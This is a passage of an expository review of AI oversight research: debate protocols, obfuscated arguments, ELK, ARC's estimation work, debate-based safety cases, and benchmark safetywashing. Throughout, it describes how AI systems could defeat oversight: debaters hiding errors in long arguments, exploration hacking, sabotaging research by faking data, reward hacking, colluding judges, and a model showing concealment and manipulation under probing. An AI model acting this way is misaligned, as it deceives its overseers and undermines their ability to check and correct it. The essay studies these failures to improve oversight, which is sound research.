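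A debater with a wrong answer can choose a supporting claim that an honest debater might make. The claim should be likely to be true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The debater assumes the claim is true, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the debater has accumulated false premises without having to know which ones are false.

This also weakens the theoretical case for debate. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters have limited power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that can be verified with the debaters' own resources. The corresponding complexity class is MA, in which one party supplies a proof and a fast randomized procedure checks it. This excludes much of what experts know. Long experience may justify an engineer's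 90% confidence that a dam will fail, even if the engineer can't give a layperson an explicit argument for it in any reasonable time.

### What a short story leaves out

Many debate experiments hide a story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it, a setup that can hardly produce an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice falsely claims that the captain in a story sold his ship. Bob can search all 5,000 words and quote the sentence in which the captain gives the ship away. Alice's claim depends on few steps, and a model that can read the whole text at once can find the bad one. Alice can still quote selectively or argue about what a character meant. These experiments therefore test how well a judge weighs evidence that both debaters can find.

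A protocol with no defence against obfuscation could pass such a test as easily as one with a good defence. In the formula from the previous section, q would be close to 1 for this failure, so a pass would be almost no evidence against it. The mathematics and programming tasks in the 2026 experiments leave more room for obfuscation, because a critic may suspect that a long solution is wrong but not find the faulty line.

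This criticism applies to particular experiments and doesn't show that experiments are useless. Irving and others pointed out that optimal play might require too much computation, but only debates between people, held years later, showed that a dishonest player could often create this problem in ordinary language. Those debates used human judges and hard questions, and although the players were weak, the problem they were tested on also matters for strong players.

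### Writing out every step

Theorists have replied by redesigning the game. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras did so first in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). In the original theory, an honest debater might need to simulate an exponential number of steps. In the new protocols, a polynomial number is enough, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the version for calculations that consult human judgement along the way:

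1. Alice claims that a long calculation comes out as "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and Bob disputes this.
2. At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is 1 rather than 0, given the earlier results it depends on.
3. Alice and Bob contribute to a random number that neither controls. Together with Alice's probability, it fixes the result of the step.
4. Bob may stop the debate at any step by objecting to Alice's probability.
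5. If he does, the judge examines only that step, by sampling human judgement on it many times. She rules against Alice if the probability is far enough off, and for Alice otherwise. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step stands.

In the dam example, Alice would have to break her calculations down until a person could judge every step. Bob, with similar computing power, could redo each step and stop at the faulty one. The judge's work depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors, and doesn't grow with the number of steps. The protocol's constants make the proof work but are impractical. Even for the least sensitive calculations the protocol covers, its formula requires more than 19 million samples on the disputed step.

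The bigger burden falls on Alice, who must write the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when a version that another AI could judge is short. The original game avoided this by exploring only one path through the argument. Doubly-efficient debate solves the hidden-error problem by giving up this shortcut, so it loses much of what made debate attractive for very large arguments.

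### Making the liar bet

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to restore the shortcut. Alice, the prover, again splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only states how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice then chooses one and bets on whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They split that claim in turn, and a person judges the claim they reach at the end. Along the way, Alice can also win bets when Bob's probabilities for the parts don't fit the probability he gave for the whole.

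In the dam example, Bob can say that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong and that each has a 99% chance of being right. If Alice picks a step and bets that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is right and loses 0.99 when it is wrong. On average she makes

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Betting the other way also earns zero on average. Alice can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't. She also gets a small opening reward when her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. When she can't profit from betting, this reward gives her a reason to answer correctly.

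If all 100 steps are right and Bob still gives each a 99% chance, an honest Alice can bet that he is too low, but she earns only 0.01. By making small errors in many places, Bob can reject a true conclusion at little cost. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need an assumption they call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

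P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

The dam argument is very unstable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two errors occur together, the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ has to be 100. A conclusion supported by many independent pieces of evidence is more stable. The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn this majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, would have to change sides, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

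The theorem has two halves. First, suppose Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly and has a stable way of splitting the original one. Then, except on a small share of questions, she can earn at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

on average, whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels of splitting and the final human check can pay up to 1. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. For the dam, with ρ = 100 and a single level, it is 1/10,000. Second, for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average earnings to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. Stability isn't needed for the second half, so a false claim can't win reliably just because its argument is delicate.

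This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. For 100 parts, that term is about 10⁹⁰, so Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time.

### What the theorem leaves unproved

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. It builds him with a procedure that cannot be run, because every step uses the correct answers. The paper recommends training methods that converge to the right equilibrium, but whether real language model training does so is an empirical question.

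The theorem also doesn't show which real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the arguments in much empirical science and legal reasoning are stable, that mathematical proofs may not be, and that a computer could check the proofs instead. The guarantee is an average over questions, so it gives Alice an incentive to answer correctly most of the time but doesn't ensure the right verdict in every debate. The researchers leave systematic errors in human judgement to later work. Another reason for caution is that an earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the six authors found and corrected the mistake.

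In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up claims. One reply suggested that she might already have expected the problem to affect only true claims. The protocol does shift it to those claims. In the earlier game, an obfuscated argument could win for a false claim. Under the new protocol it loses, but so does a true claim whose only supporting arguments are equally delicate. This is safer, but it may make the system useless on questions where both debaters know the answer.

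In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried the protocol on language models, in what they call its first end-to-end test. They used small open models, starting with copies of Llama 3.2 1B as prover and estimator, and larger models in place of the human at the end. They report that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, and they attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what the agents can learn through gradient-based training.

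That could be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The prover had at most 20 rounds of updates. The estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability in the runs without training. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on the larger models' verdicts, whereas the theory would reward it for limiting the prover's winnings. Their questions came from QuALITY, the collection of short stories, where obfuscated arguments are unlikely to arise. A success would have shown that models can learn the game, but not that the game solves the problem it was designed for.

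Even a good protocol would be only one part of a plan. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has several premises, one of which is that the protocol has no obfuscated arguments. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can win honestly and still use its choice of arguments to convey information the judge didn't ask for. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* rejects the argument that a truthful model would solve alignment because people could ask it what to do. He calls this a motte and bailey, in which people defend a modest claim and then rely on a much stronger one.

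### One bad world is enough

The disagreement over ELK is mainly about what counts as success. Christiano explained his standard in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes an algorithm for training a system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it fails badly. If he can, he rejects the algorithm and looks for a better one. Otherwise, he fills in the algorithm's details, which usually makes a failure easier to find.

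His own examples lead to ELK. The first is a planner like the vault's, which fails when it tampers with the cameras. He then adds AI assistants, perhaps through debate, to point out what people have missed. But if the AI found its model of the world by searching a vast number of possibilities, the assistants can't redo that search in pieces. They therefore can't explain the facts that only the model captures, such as which program is running on a computer outside the camera's view. People must then either trust the model blindly or give up its useful predictions.

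His third proposal is to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts the same data. In the failure story, the AI might model everything as atoms and take its predictions directly from the simulation. Explaining how atoms relate to diamonds or people would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would leave the explanation out. Christiano noticed that this story contradicts itself, because a computer can't simulate every atom in a world that includes the computer. But the same problem arises if the AI uses a simpler set of concepts that is alien to people. He concluded that this could happen and kept looking.

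A high average score doesn't count as a partial solution under this method. A truth probe may do well on 20 different models, but those results don't rule out a story in which it picks out human belief instead of truth in the next one. Similarly, a long list of cases where a conjecture holds doesn't make up for a single counterexample.

Experiments can still matter, because Christiano rejects failure stories that contradict what he knows about the world. He is also willing to add assumptions about the world if they make alignment possible. Good evidence that capable models always keep a simple representation of truth would rule out many of the failure stories about probes. To get such evidence, an experimenter would have to look for conditions under which the representation disappears.

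### Who needs the worst case

Christiano takes seriously the objection that nobody can meet this standard. He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which he could tell no plausible story of disaster, and called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. In a discussion of the method, one sceptic said that nobody could yet sketch the alignment equivalent of a bridge that wouldn't fall down. Christiano answered with a more basic intuition that if he writes a program and it starts searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he has probably made an avoidable mistake. Insecure software may also be the normal result of careless programming, but people can do better. This intuition explains why he is optimistic, but it isn't much of an argument.

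He has better arguments for trying. It is quicker to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. The search might also turn up a simple case in which misalignment seems unavoidable. He never claimed that theory could replace experiments, and he wanted both kinds of work to go on in parallel. He thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case "empirical work is all that matters".

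Another reply is that a method may not need to handle the worst case. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons for planning around the worst case, and they don't apply to every use. If a probe monitors a model that hasn't been pushed to evade it, a low error rate may be useful even without a worst-case guarantee. The method might still fail suddenly on future models, and how much that matters depends on how likely such models are.

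In *Returning to ARC*, written in 2026 when he came back as executive director, Christiano guesses that existing methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He still sees danger in the other 70–80% of cases, because developers may apply workable methods badly. So even a leading advocate of worst-case research thinks it more likely than not that less ambitious methods could work in principle. He now presents ARC's approach as a backup plan.

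One commenter objected that today's systems already fail to do what people intend, so it made little sense to ask whether current methods would keep working. Christiano replied that these systems are not yet taking over and that developers could push the existing methods much harder. The two were using different standards of success. The same difference affects the debate about experiments, because a method can reduce harm from today's models without solving the problem that ELK posed.

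### Problems that come with a score

A broader criticism is that the alignment problem will change when systems leave the laboratory. If models behave differently once they can do real damage, methods tuned on weak models may stop working at that point. Christiano disagrees with the strong form of this criticism. He thinks researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking (a model getting a high score by cheating) in the laboratory and measure whether their remedies work.

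In 2026 Christiano went further, saying he sees no interesting conceptual difference between a model that hacks into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government. He sees the second as a scaled-up version of the first. If so, small failures are informative about large ones, which supports using small experiments. Christiano also concludes that if the important failures are already visible, researchers have little reason to wait for more before working on fundamentally new methods.

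Research might also drift away from the original problems because researchers prefer questions on which they can measure progress. A 2026 paper on Anthropic's alignment blog, about using AI to automate alignment research, focuses on failures such as deception partly because public benchmarks already exist for them. It contrasts these with hard-to-supervise tasks such as scalable oversight and ELK. The choice makes sense for that project, because an automated researcher could make mistakes on the harder problems without anyone noticing. But if enough researchers choose problems this way, the field will learn most about the ones that are easiest to score.

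### How ARC's own subject changed

ARC's work after 2021 is a useful comparison because ARC posed ELK and had strong reason to stay close to it. One idea it worked on was mechanistic anomaly detection. In ELK's vault example, the predicted footage normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, but after a clever theft it shows one because someone has tampered with the camera. A system with an explanation of the normal case could raise an alarm when the footage showed a diamond for a different reason, without anyone having to translate the predictor's concepts into human language.

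To make "reason" precise, ARC studied heuristic arguments, which estimate what a calculation will do from its structure without proving the result. A typical argument treats two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, and the structure of the system shows that they are independent, so the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the system on random inputs would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

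The work then moved toward this kind of estimation. The talk *Low probability estimation* covers research on rare outputs of neural networks, where methods that look inside the network beat naive sampling. In 2025 ARC took up a more specific goal, the matching sampling principle. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs estimates its average output with an expected squared error of

ε² · Var

where Var is the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that an estimator can do at least as well in a similar amount of time by reasoning from the network's structure, given a short enough explanation of it. The explanation is for an algorithm and may be incomprehensible to people.

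The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Suppose it has no useful explanation, starts from an estimate of zero, and checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, all of which give the output 1. It should then estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas ordinary sampling would give 1. The estimator may not assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. A benchmark score depends on this assumption, so by ruling it out ARC has kept the part of the worst-case standard that most probe experiments give up.

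The revived work has given up other parts of the original problem. A prominent recent result measures error averaged over the possible weights of simple networks, with inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. It does not cover trained language models facing real users. *Competing with sampling* also assumes a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic, and concentrates on estimating how often the detector would flag an output. It acknowledges that a smarter model could fool the detector but mostly leaves that problem aside, even though the central difficulty of ELK is that the overseer can be fooled.

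In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account, an ARC researcher writes that anomaly detection is now "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he can't say how it would work. He also describes a danger much like the obfuscated argument. Cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, inspecting the finished model wouldn't help. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

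The theorists have also simplified the problem, but differently from the experimenters. Truth-probe studies use real language models and measure success by average scores, while ARC refuses to generalize from samples and works with networks simple enough to analyse. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

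## The case that weaker tests reassure falsely

An experiment that has drifted away from the original problem may waste its researchers' time, but it does more harm if it succeeds and persuades someone to deploy an unsafe system. Suppose a truth probe is right about 95% of the statements in a dataset, and its creators warn that nobody had trained the model to evade it. The developer summarizes this as a lie detector with 95% accuracy and leaves out the warning. A manager reads the summary and lets the model work unsupervised. Nobody has lied, but the manager is relying on the probe to catch a model that may have learned to evade it, which nobody tested.

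A weak test reassures falsely only if it succeeds, someone drops its conditions from a summary, and a decision depends on that summary. Weak tests do succeed, but that isn't a fault in them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, applies the principle from measurement theory that a test is valid only for a particular interpretation and use of its score. For example, a 95% accurate probe might be a good way to choose which answers a person should check without being a reason to stop checking.

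### What a developer would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) outlined one based on debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Its details are hypothetical, but it shows which results a developer would need before relying on debate.

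In their scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. One copy advises the researchers and can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre, where it might spend 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The system might sabotage the research, for instance by faking data. To prevent this, the company trains it through debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

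The argument rests on four claims. The table gives the state of the evidence when the sketch appeared in 2025.

| Claim | Experimental support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | Little: models had learned to win simple debates | No known way to rule out that the agent is holding back |
| Playing well means answering correctly | Some, where debaters had information the judge lacked | Human bias, and whether real arguments are stable |
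| The error rate stays low during use | None | Depends on continual retraining |
| A low error rate cannot lead to disaster | None | Depends on an analysis of possible attacks |

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. A debater might be able to make a winning counterargument but never use it, because doing so would reveal something the model is hiding. Its scores would level off, just as they would if it had mastered the game. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the opponent can't reduce the frozen debater's reward, that is some evidence that the frozen debater wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say they don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee. They also admit that treating exploration hacking as the main danger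 is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the box for supporting evidence empty.

The argument that good play leads to correct answers is indirect, because nobody can check a superhuman system's answers directly. It relies on an imagined procedure that asks a judge about every branch of the argument tree. Debate is supposed to reach the same answer by following a single path. This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, which prover-estimator debate is meant to do. It also requires stability, and the evidence box for that is also blank.

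The imaginary procedure could be wrong. A debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part at a time wouldn't notice. Some truths, like the engineer's well-founded doubts about the dam, may have no argument to explore.

The human judges are another source of error. Their random mistakes should average out during training, but if the judges share a bias, the debaters would learn to exploit it. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring such biases in trial debates on questions with known answers, but warn that the results may not carry over to other questions. In practice a model would stand in for the judges, so the developer would also need evidence that the model imitates them accurately and doesn't collude with the debaters.

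Existing experiments may miss one human weakness, the habit of trusting an adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that some studies compare debate to an AI adviser that argues at random for a right or wrong answer. A judge who always defers to this adviser does badly. If the adviser were usually right, deferring would usually work, and the judge would have less practice at noticing when the adviser was wrong.

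### Why the stakes have to be low

The third and fourth claims are what allow the developer to accept some errors. Christiano's bound for low-stakes settings, described earlier, assumed a perfect training objective. Debate won't provide one, so Buhl and colleagues add a term for the share of answers, ε′, that remain wrong after training. Constants aside, the total shortfall is then at most

ρ · k · √T + ρ · ε′ · T

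where ρ, k and T again stand for the largest cost of one bad decision, the delay before retraining and the number of decisions. With ρ and k both set to 1 and an error rate of 1%, each term comes to 100 after 10,000 decisions. After a million decisions the first term is 1,000 and the second is 10,000. Retraining can't remove errors that the judge fails to penalize, so they keep adding up for as long as the system is in use.

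The sketch addresses the risk of sabotage by counting errors. It pessimistically treats each error as the worst action available to the agent, then argues that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, 1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage takes 30. If the errors are independent, a run will contain about ten bad actions, and the chance of reaching 30 is less than one in a million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes only bad actions in the hundredth has the same average error rate. The argument therefore works only if retraining holds the rate down within each run, and the sketch offers no experiment showing that it would.

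Buhl and colleagues say that the last two claims fail in high-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes. They think the main use is in early systems that help with alignment research under careful conditions.

Later work has filled some of the gaps, including the proof for prover-estimator debate and Kenton and colleagues' training experiments. But a developer who cited these results today would still have no experiment to support either claim about deployment.

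### How conditions get lost

The sketch also shows that researchers can report a limited result briefly without exaggerating it. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques." In a forum version of the paper, UK AISI states the central claim in one line: "Debate + exploration guarantees + solution to obfuscated arguments + good human input solves outer alignment." (Outer alignment means finding a training objective that matches what the developers want.) The next sentence limits the conclusions about the trained system to low-stakes settings. Still, a careless reader could overlook the three other conditions and conclude that debate alone solves outer alignment.

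There is evidence that this happens to other tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Its main questions are ambiguous, so a model's guesses can reveal its stereotypes. A second set supplies the missing context, and BBQ's creators clearly presented it as a comparison for the first. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented scores on the second set as a safety result. They conclude that researchers can't rely on the instructions they give for using their benchmarks, since hardly anyone enforces them.

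They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in general ability as an improvement in safety. To find out which benchmarks allow this, they gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and common sense. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. In the table, 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

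| Benchmark | What counts as a good result | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

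The ordinary tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three benchmarks look much like ordinary tests. About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. Researchers have used two of them, QuALITY and GPQA, to study scalable oversight, and QuALITY supplied the stories for many debate experiments.

It would be a mistake to conclude that those debate experiments measured only general ability. They usually keep the models fixed and ask whether a judge does better with a debate than without one. The correlation concerns a different use of the same questions, which is to compare one model with another. Ren and colleagues recognize this distinction in their discussion of the Brier score, a measure of how good a model's stated probabilities are. On yes-or-no questions it splits into two parts:

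Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

where p is the true chance of being right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better. The score can be useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model. Between different models, it mostly rewards accuracy. In the same way, a debate experiment on QuALITY may be sound, while a developer who advertised a new model's higher QuALITY score as progress on oversight would be misleading people.

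Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep to a norm of holding the model fixed once a benchmark became popular. They didn't study methods that look inside models, so their results don't directly apply to truth probes. They also wouldn't want researchers to return to the original proposals. They blame the abstract arguments of alignment theory for much of the confusion and want to replace those arguments with measurement, whereas the critics in the previous section wanted experiments to follow the theory more closely.

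One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post about the paper, objected that the correlations describe the history of AI and may reveal little about the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which alone could produce a correlation. A researcher could also lower the correlation by including more models with special safety training. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and might not persist. According to the post, truthfulness scores had followed capability less closely among weaker models. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to the models of 2026, but the warning about how people use scores doesn't depend on them.

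Later reviews give more reasons to distrust a summary that only reports good "safety" scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models quite differently. A word like "bias" can cover several things, so these differences don't necessarily mean the benchmarks were badly built. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it surveyed used isolated, single-turn exchanges. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

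### What developers have relied on

No developer seems to have publicly justified deploying a model in 2025 or 2026 by citing debate experiments or a truth probe. For these two methods, false reassurance is so far a worry about future use. But developers publish only part of their reasoning, and some of their published decisions come close to this kind of justification.

The clearest example concerns a different kind of test, a release criterion for xAI's Grok models. For loss of control, the company's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set the criterion as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK," a benchmark that asks a model a question neutrally, then pressures it to lie and compares the answers. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed. xAI planned to add other thresholds and described further safeguards, but this was the only numerical limit it gave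 for that risk.

The same document warned that sound, realistic evaluations are hard to build and that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, but the threshold did not account for either problem. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment.

Its successor, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), names no benchmark or threshold in its passages on loss of control. They list "scalable model oversight" among the company's main practices without explaining what it involves. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, but nothing in these passages suggests that xAI uses it. The new framework does tell decision-makers to consider how reliable each evaluation is, which the earlier single threshold left out.

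Anthropic has come closest to using probes in this way. According to *Section 4a*, which summarizes part of the system card (the developer's published account of its testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined the model's internal activity while it was breaking rules. They regularly found signs of concealment and strategic manipulation, even when the model's written reasoning showed none. Anthropic used similar probing techniques on Claude Opus 4.7. It also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use Mythos Preview in agentic tools.

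These probes help assess a deployed model, but they tested for signs of misconduct rather than whether the model's statements were true, and in this case the results gave reasons for concern. They were also one source of evidence among many. Anthropic had already combined tests of sabotage, reward hacking and awareness of being tested in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

The overall verdict can still be too confident. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's conclusion that alignment risk was "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview." *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, praises the card's honesty about its limits but argues that the methods don't support some of its conclusions, though it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. For example, monitoring written reasoning misses whatever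 the model doesn't write down. Many of the AI evaluators also came from the same family as the model, so they may agree because they share its blind spots.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme against its developers. The reviewers objected that the argument relied on human oversight without specifying how the oversight would work. People may trust automated systems too readily or stop paying attention to frequent alerts, and a model may produce more than they can review. The reviewers also argued that tests of a model can never justify deploying a potentially very dangerous system unless the developer's processes are sound too, a principle that aviation and nuclear power already follow.

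*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related complaint about safety cases for AI. In those industries, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Much of the AI work uses the name for an argument written after development to justify deployment, and the name may inspire more confidence than the argument warrants. The debate sketch is a partial exception, because it appeared before anyone had built the system and covers training during use.

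### What it would cost to withhold weak tests

Researchers usually state the limits of their tests. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), for instance, studies a detector that reads a model's activations and flags suspicious answers for more expensive checking. Its introduction warns that false alarms rise substantially when the detector's training data differ from the data it is used on. A developer who ignored that warning would be at fault, and withholding the result would hardly have prevented the mistake.

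It makes more sense to put the burden of proof on whoever relies on the result. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) distinguishes proving a guarantee under stated assumptions from justifying reliance on it in a particular application. By that standard, a detector's past successes don't show that it will catch forms of deception nobody anticipated, so the developer has to give other reasons to think it will.

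Withholding weak tests would also deprive developers of warnings. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is concealing something, and a probe detects half of such cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. An alarm raises the probability of concealment to about 85%, but the absence of one lowers it only to about 5%. The probe would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe, but a developer would be foolish not to use it. If Anthropic had waited for a probe that met ELK's worst-case standard, it would have missed the signs of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview.

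Developers also release models whether or not good tests exist, and without weak tests they might rely on something worse, such as a single honesty score. Buhl and colleagues give another reason to keep working on debate in small steps. Developers may soon hand much of alignment research to AI systems, and people who understand scalable oversight will be better able to judge what those systems propose.

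## Does a hidden text stand in for a superhuman debater?

Early experimenters had no superhuman debaters, so they gave ordinary debaters a text and hid it from the judge, much as the 2018 digit test hid an image. Researchers call this information asymmetry. It can create a large gap between modest debaters and even a brilliant judge, because she doesn't know what happens in a story she hasn't read. Letting her read the story would close that gap, but it wouldn't close a gap in capability.

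The experiments in this section test only whether a judge can recognise the truth in a debate. The debaters follow written instructions, and in some cases a model picks the best of several drafts, but nobody trains the debaters on the judge's verdicts.

### Stories the judge has not read

Most of the hidden texts come from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues used with a time limit. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues used QuALITY to test debates with human debaters and human judges, first with one turn and then with two. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

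Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. Their debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't see, and the judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. As mentioned earlier, debate worked in this study with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues then got debate to work with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They took questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset and kept only those that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. They paired each right answer with the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

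Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The researchers generated 16 drafts of each argument and had a model choose the most persuasive. The judges were models and 21 people, whom the researchers had picked from a group of 30 because they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well.

| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
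| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between no help and the full text. In earlier work, people who had read the texts scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions. The human judges nearly matched that score by reading transcripts of at most 900 words, although Khan and colleagues expected people who had read the texts to score above 89% on their more strictly selected questions.

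The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. The model judges scored only slightly higher.

When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because the change helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. Making the consultant more persuasive made the judges less accurate. The debate result is close to the goal of the original debate proposal, and the researchers achieved it without using correct answers, since they selected arguments only for winning approval.

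### Quotes that nobody can fake

Quote verification may explain much of the experiment's success. Debaters could mark a passage as a quotation, and a program checked whether the words appeared in the story. If they did, the judge saw the quote labelled as verified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes.

In the earlier example of the captain's ship, Alice can't quote the sale she made up, because the story contains none. At best, she can quote something suggestive, such as the captain complaining about money. Bob quotes the sentence that refutes her, and the program confirms the quote. The judge now has a reliable piece of the text that the experimenter hid from her.

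A judge could do well on this basis without weighing a single argument. Suppose that a clearly supporting sentence exists for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, independently. The judge picks whichever side has such a quote, and flips a coin if both or neither do. The right side alone has one in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of debates. In another 32%, she has to flip the coin and is right half the time. Her accuracy is

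64% + 16% = 80%

If debaters could invent quotes, every side would have one and she would be back at 50%.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that judges in Khan and colleagues' study did better with the quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. Extra rounds of debate didn't help either. Debate is supposed to work by having debaters expose each other's errors, but they gain little by doing so if the judge can settle the question after the opening statements.

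A quote checker is a fair model of some real tasks. For example, a supervisor might have to work out what an AI system did from a million lines of logs that she has no time to read, and a program could confirm that a quoted line is in them. A quote checker is a poor model of the dam example, where the judge could read all 100 calculations and still not know which one was wrong. A program can't verify a step of reasoning just by finding it in the document.

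### Taking the text away

Kenton and colleagues tested this two years before the Google DeepMind training experiment described earlier. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three hid a text from the judge. Five, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, showed the judge everything the debaters saw. The ninth used college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and that model and three weaker ones served as judges.

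On the hidden-text tasks, debate beat consultancy. It also beat answering without the text for every judge but the weakest. But every judge did best when it read the text itself, even when the debaters were stronger models than the judge.

The five text tasks with nothing hidden gave a much less favourable result:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
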